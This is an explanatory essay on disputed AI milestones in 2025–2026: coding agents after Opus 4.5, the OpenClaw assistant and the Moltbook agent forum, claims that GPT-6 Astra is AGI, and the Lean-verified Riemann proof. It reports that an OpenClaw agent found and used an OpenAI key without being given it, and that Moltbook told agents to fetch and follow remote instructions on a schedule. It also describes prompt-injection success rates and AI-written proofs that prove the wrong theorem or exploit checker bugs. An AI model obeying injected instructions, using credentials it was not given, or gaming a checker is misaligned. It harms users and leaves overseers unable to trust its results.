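Some programmers noticed no such change. One tried to get an agent to build a note-taking app from plain descriptions and found almost no improvement since August. A second programmer, who worked on a project with a million lines of code, found that Opus 4.5 had finally made agents worth using for most changes. The two largely agreed once they compared their work. The second had mostly given the model well-defined changes to existing code, while the first had wanted it to turn a loose description into a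 sound design.

By contrast, Nathan Lambert says in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that agents were much easier to use on new projects than on established ones. He agrees that agents crossed a meaningful threshold with Opus 4.5, but Claude Code seemed to him to improve weeks after the model's release, so he suspects that a small change to the product produced a large gain, "real (or perceived)". Fowler also partly credits the harness, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models.

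The measured trend doesn't show a matching jump in the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing at the pace it had held for over a year. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about five hours, slightly below the five and a half hours expected if time horizons had doubled every four months since GPT-5 in August. SWE-bench Verified could hardly have shown a jump, because Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2% and faulty problems kept the practical maximum near 84%.

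A steady improvement can still change users' behaviour suddenly if it makes agents worth using for many people at about the same time. Users whose work is harder to check might have noticed no change. November was probably a milestone in usefulness for a large group of programmers, but the evidence that the models' abilities rose suddenly is much weaker.

Willison's work that Sunday evening was close to the right experiment, because he changed the model and kept the programmer, project and harness the same. But he knew which model he was using, and the remaining problems may have been easy. A better test would randomly assign tasks to Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, hide the model's name, and run each model in both the October and January versions of Claude Code. If Opus 4.5 did much better in both versions, the model would explain most of the improvement. If both models did better in the January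 version, Lambert's suspicion would look right.

Willison asked AI companies for examples of prompts that the old model failed and the new one solved. Such examples would help if the company also published how many times it tried each prompt and which tasks the new model does worse than the old one.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The next dispute was about what happens when people let agents act with little supervision. In November 2025, the developer Peter Steinberger released a free personal assistant that he eventually renamed OpenClaw. It runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and can use email, calendars and files or spend money if the user permits it.

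OpenClaw became a sensation in late January 2026. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project had two million visitors within a few days. Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht then opened Moltbook, a discussion site for the agents. By the end of the week, users had directed more than a million agents to set up accounts there. Some press reports compared Moltbook to the arrival of AGI or the *singularity*, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human abilities.

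Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that users brought their agents to the site by sending them a link to instructions for registering and posting. The instructions also included scheduling a recurring job to fetch further instructions from Moltbook, at least four hours after the last visit, and follow them. The agents kept coming back because their users had given them this schedule.

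OpenClaw mostly relied on models that people could already use. Its defaults were Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama was more than a year old. Steinberger added a harness that connected a model to someone's accounts, kept notes between sessions and woke the agent at intervals. With this set-up, one agent negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought its user a car. Another received a voice message, converted the recording to a different format, found a key for OpenAI's transcription service and used it to transcribe the message.

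Access to such agents widened, but less than one might infer from the number of accounts. The software was free, and people could control it from a familiar messaging app. But Willison noted that it was a lot of trouble to set up, and users might still have to pay for the model. Accessibility changed much less than it did with ChatGPT, which anyone could open in a browser.

The autonomy users granted changed more. An agent that reads its owner's email and acts overnight is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, whatever model it runs. Willison, who hadn't been brave enough to install OpenClaw, thought it was the project most likely to cause AI's equivalent of the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986 after managers had grown used to a known fault. He expected people to take bigger and bigger risks as long as nothing terrible happened.

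His main worry was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. In the chart Anthropic published with Opus 4.5, a single attempt against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Opus 4.5 still resisted these attacks better than the other models on the chart. An agent that reads strangers' posts several times a day gives attackers many attempts.

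*Agents Unleashed* describes real damage, including runaway costs, leaked passwords and add-ons that stole data, but argues that agents are not "anywhere close" to AGI and that the posts on Moltbook differ little from what language models have written since GPT-3. Willison also found a lot of predictable science fiction about consciousness, but some posts were useful, such as one that explained how an agent could operate an Android phone remotely.

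Whether the posts were the agents' own depends partly on what "own" means. An agent may post without anyone's approval but on a topic its user chose. *Agents Unleashed* attributes the posts to prompts and to the descriptions that users wrote in the agents' memory files. Some posts may have come from people, who could have registered and posted by typing the same commands as the agents. Activity was also low for the number of agents. An early screenshot shows 32,912 agents but only 25,176 posts and comments.

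Records from the agents' computers would show which posts a person had dictated. Researchers could give some agents blank memory files and see whether they still wrote manifestos, to find out how much the files mattered. They could also ask the same model, outside Moltbook, to write a post for a forum of AI agents. If the results were indistinguishable from the Moltbook posts, those posts would be evidence about how models write fiction and not about what agents want. Evidence of a lasting goal would have to come from what an agent did elsewhere, such as spending its owner's money to pursue the plan in its manifesto.

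The claim of a turning point is strongest if it is about demand. Many people wanted an agent with access to their private lives so much that they ignored obvious risks. This doesn't show that the agents could handle so much autonomy. To settle that, someone would need to follow a sample of users for several months and record what the agents finished without help and what harm their mistakes caused. Good results with few losses would mean that earlier users had been too cautious, but their caution was sensible if most users lost data or gave up.

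### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

The talk of AGI around GPT-6 Astra came from the industry's leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly told journalists at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he expected people in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time. He added that "it might be about this model". He went further in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 7 September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

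Reports conflict on whether OpenAI itself made the claim. Information Age's headline attributes it to the company, but the words it quotes are Brockman's, and he hedged most of them. OpenAI described Astra as "a generational leap in capability", which is a different claim. Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The quotations show that Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes AGI has arrived, but they don't amount to a declaration that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Brockman could speak about AGI more freely than before because the main terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI.

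The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The evidence was patchy. For example, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

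On newer tests, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer, and scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model. Combining the best results of several systems can create the false impression that one general system achieved them all.

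ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence. He was confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

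Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but this would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything. He could make his prediction more informative by choosing children's tasks now and giving them to children and the next few models.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a judgment either way. This is a good objection to Brockman and Huang's bare claims, but one can still choose a definition and judge a system against it. For example, Astra appears to fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, even without counting physical work. It matched or beat freelancers on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it didn't meet Epoch AI's standards for employees.

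The claim is better supported under Chollet's definition, because Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are much stronger evidence of efficient learning than earlier systems' results. However, its scores differed greatly between the two harnesses, which leaves some doubt about how broadly it can learn.

Brockman also based his view on Astra's ability to use a computer "often at superhuman speed". Speed is weak evidence here, as GPT-4o's results on GDPval showed. Astra's failures on OSWorld 2.0 are a better guide to what still limits it.

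Further tests of Astra can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on a definition. Brockman expects people to say in a couple of years that AGI arrived in 2026. He could help by turning that remark into a specific forecast of what they will be able to observe by September 2028. For example, he could predict the share of ordinary remote jobs that a single system released in 2026 can do when evaluators go back and test it.

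### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the *zeta function*, a formula closely connected to prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly ½, except for the negative even integers. If this is true, the number of primes up to a large number *N* differs from a standard estimate by only around √*N*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

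On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found one. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He didn't publish a conventional paper, because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long by his count and he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

Alpöge's rough timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to late on the Sunday before the announcement, when he says everything came together. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He modelled the approach on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Stepanov's argument depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent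 for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with an enormously long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

### How independent checkers tested the proof

A claim that somebody has checked a proof in Lean isn't enough to show that the stated theorem has been proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained why eight days before the announcement, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-generated code needs. The code might, for example, prove a slightly different theorem from the one stated or exploit a bug in the checker.

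The day after Alpöge's announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that his proof met all four of Xena's criteria.

| What could have gone wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis | They used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted |
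| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| The checker accepts a false proof | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Eisenstadt and Metz add in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had seen at least three other mathematicians verify the proof.

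Claude helped with some of the checking, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks without Claude. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude also wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision. Con-leche comes with a proof that its checking method is sound, and Lean's official checker has verified that proof. The official checker and others also accepted Alpöge's work without relying on con-leche.

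Bugs in the checkers are a real concern. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the writing of con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models found a number of them during 2026, though he hadn't seen an agent exploit one without being asked to. A false proof would have had to get past several different programs, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. It is reasonable to treat the proof of the classical hypothesis as correct.

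People don't yet understand the proof, though. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a human-readable account. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Zvi says in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This should make it easier to study, but even a short formal proof can be hard to understand.

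The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. "AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis" and "AI helps win the Riemann prize" are therefore different milestones. Under those rules, the second can't be reached before late 2028.

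### Musk's superintelligence and LeCun's teenage driver

On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity. El Cronista (2026) notes that he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis but didn't name the model he meant or give specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions without human help. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. In replies reported by NDTV (2026), one user pointed out that the teenager has already had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving taxis already carry customers.

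If "superintelligence" means outperforming everyone at one difficult activity, LeCun's examples don't count against the claim. But a chess computer would also meet that definition, and Musk presumably meant more. If it means outperforming people at nearly everything, a single proof is far too little evidence, and LeCun is right to mention what AI can't do. His objection isn't simply the AI effect, because he doesn't deny that the proof required intelligence.

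Driving is still an awkward example because LeCun compares how quickly a person learns with how well a machine must eventually perform. He mentions "Level 5", which requires a car to manage in all conditions, but a teenager with 20 hours of practice might do badly on an icy mountain road. As with Chollet's definition, it is also hard to know how to weigh everyday experience against training data. His point about robots and children is stronger because it doesn't depend on a standard that many human beginners would fail.

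The proof is impressive evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence of autonomous capability. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human had been about to find this proof. Nestor Guillen of New York University thought Alpöge's account showed AI working "more like a tool". Both can be right, because the proof may have needed Claude's technical skill as well as Alpöge's knowledge of where to begin.

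A human-removal test would help separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's. Anthropic could give the same version of Claude the problem several times, without Alpöge's suggestions or access to anything written after 5 October. If it often found a proof, the case that this was autonomous mathematical research would be much stronger. Releasing the full conversations would also help, because the current account comes from a four-page note and a timeline that Claude compiled.

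Outside mathematicians could test how general the ability is by choosing a set of unsolved problems, as in Epoch AI's test with the Erdős problems, and publishing every failure along with the successes. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so the proof also doesn't show what the public could do with the models available to it then.

### Why the disputes continue

In each case, people can accept the same facts and still disagree because they care about different properties. A smooth capability index didn't contradict programmers who said agents had become useful, and OpenClaw users could give agents far more autonomy without a better model. One property can even improve while another gets worse. Zvi, in *AI #197*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models, so he still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

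Disagreements also arise because AI improves at different times in different kinds of work. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk, one user said the big change for security researchers came in spring 2026. Another was still struggling to get the latest models to build a game and wondered how much of the supposed turning point was marketing. A claim that "AI got good in November" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

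Another cause is that a steady trend keeps crossing thresholds. Exactly a year after Opus 4.5 came out, Willison published a post called "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". That is one every four months, about as often as METR's time horizon has been doubling. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts to bend the other way. A user can experience several turning points in a year even if the curve of AI ability has no inflection point, because each doubling makes a new set of jobs worth delegating.

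Many of the people making these claims also have something to gain. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, Brockman helps run one of those companies, and Marcus has publicly bet that AI will fall short. Alpöge's announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

These interests matter most when the evidence depends on somebody's word. Outsiders can verify the Riemann proof without trusting Anthropic, so the share listing is no reason to doubt it. But Musk's claim depends on how much of the thinking was Claude's, which they can't verify.
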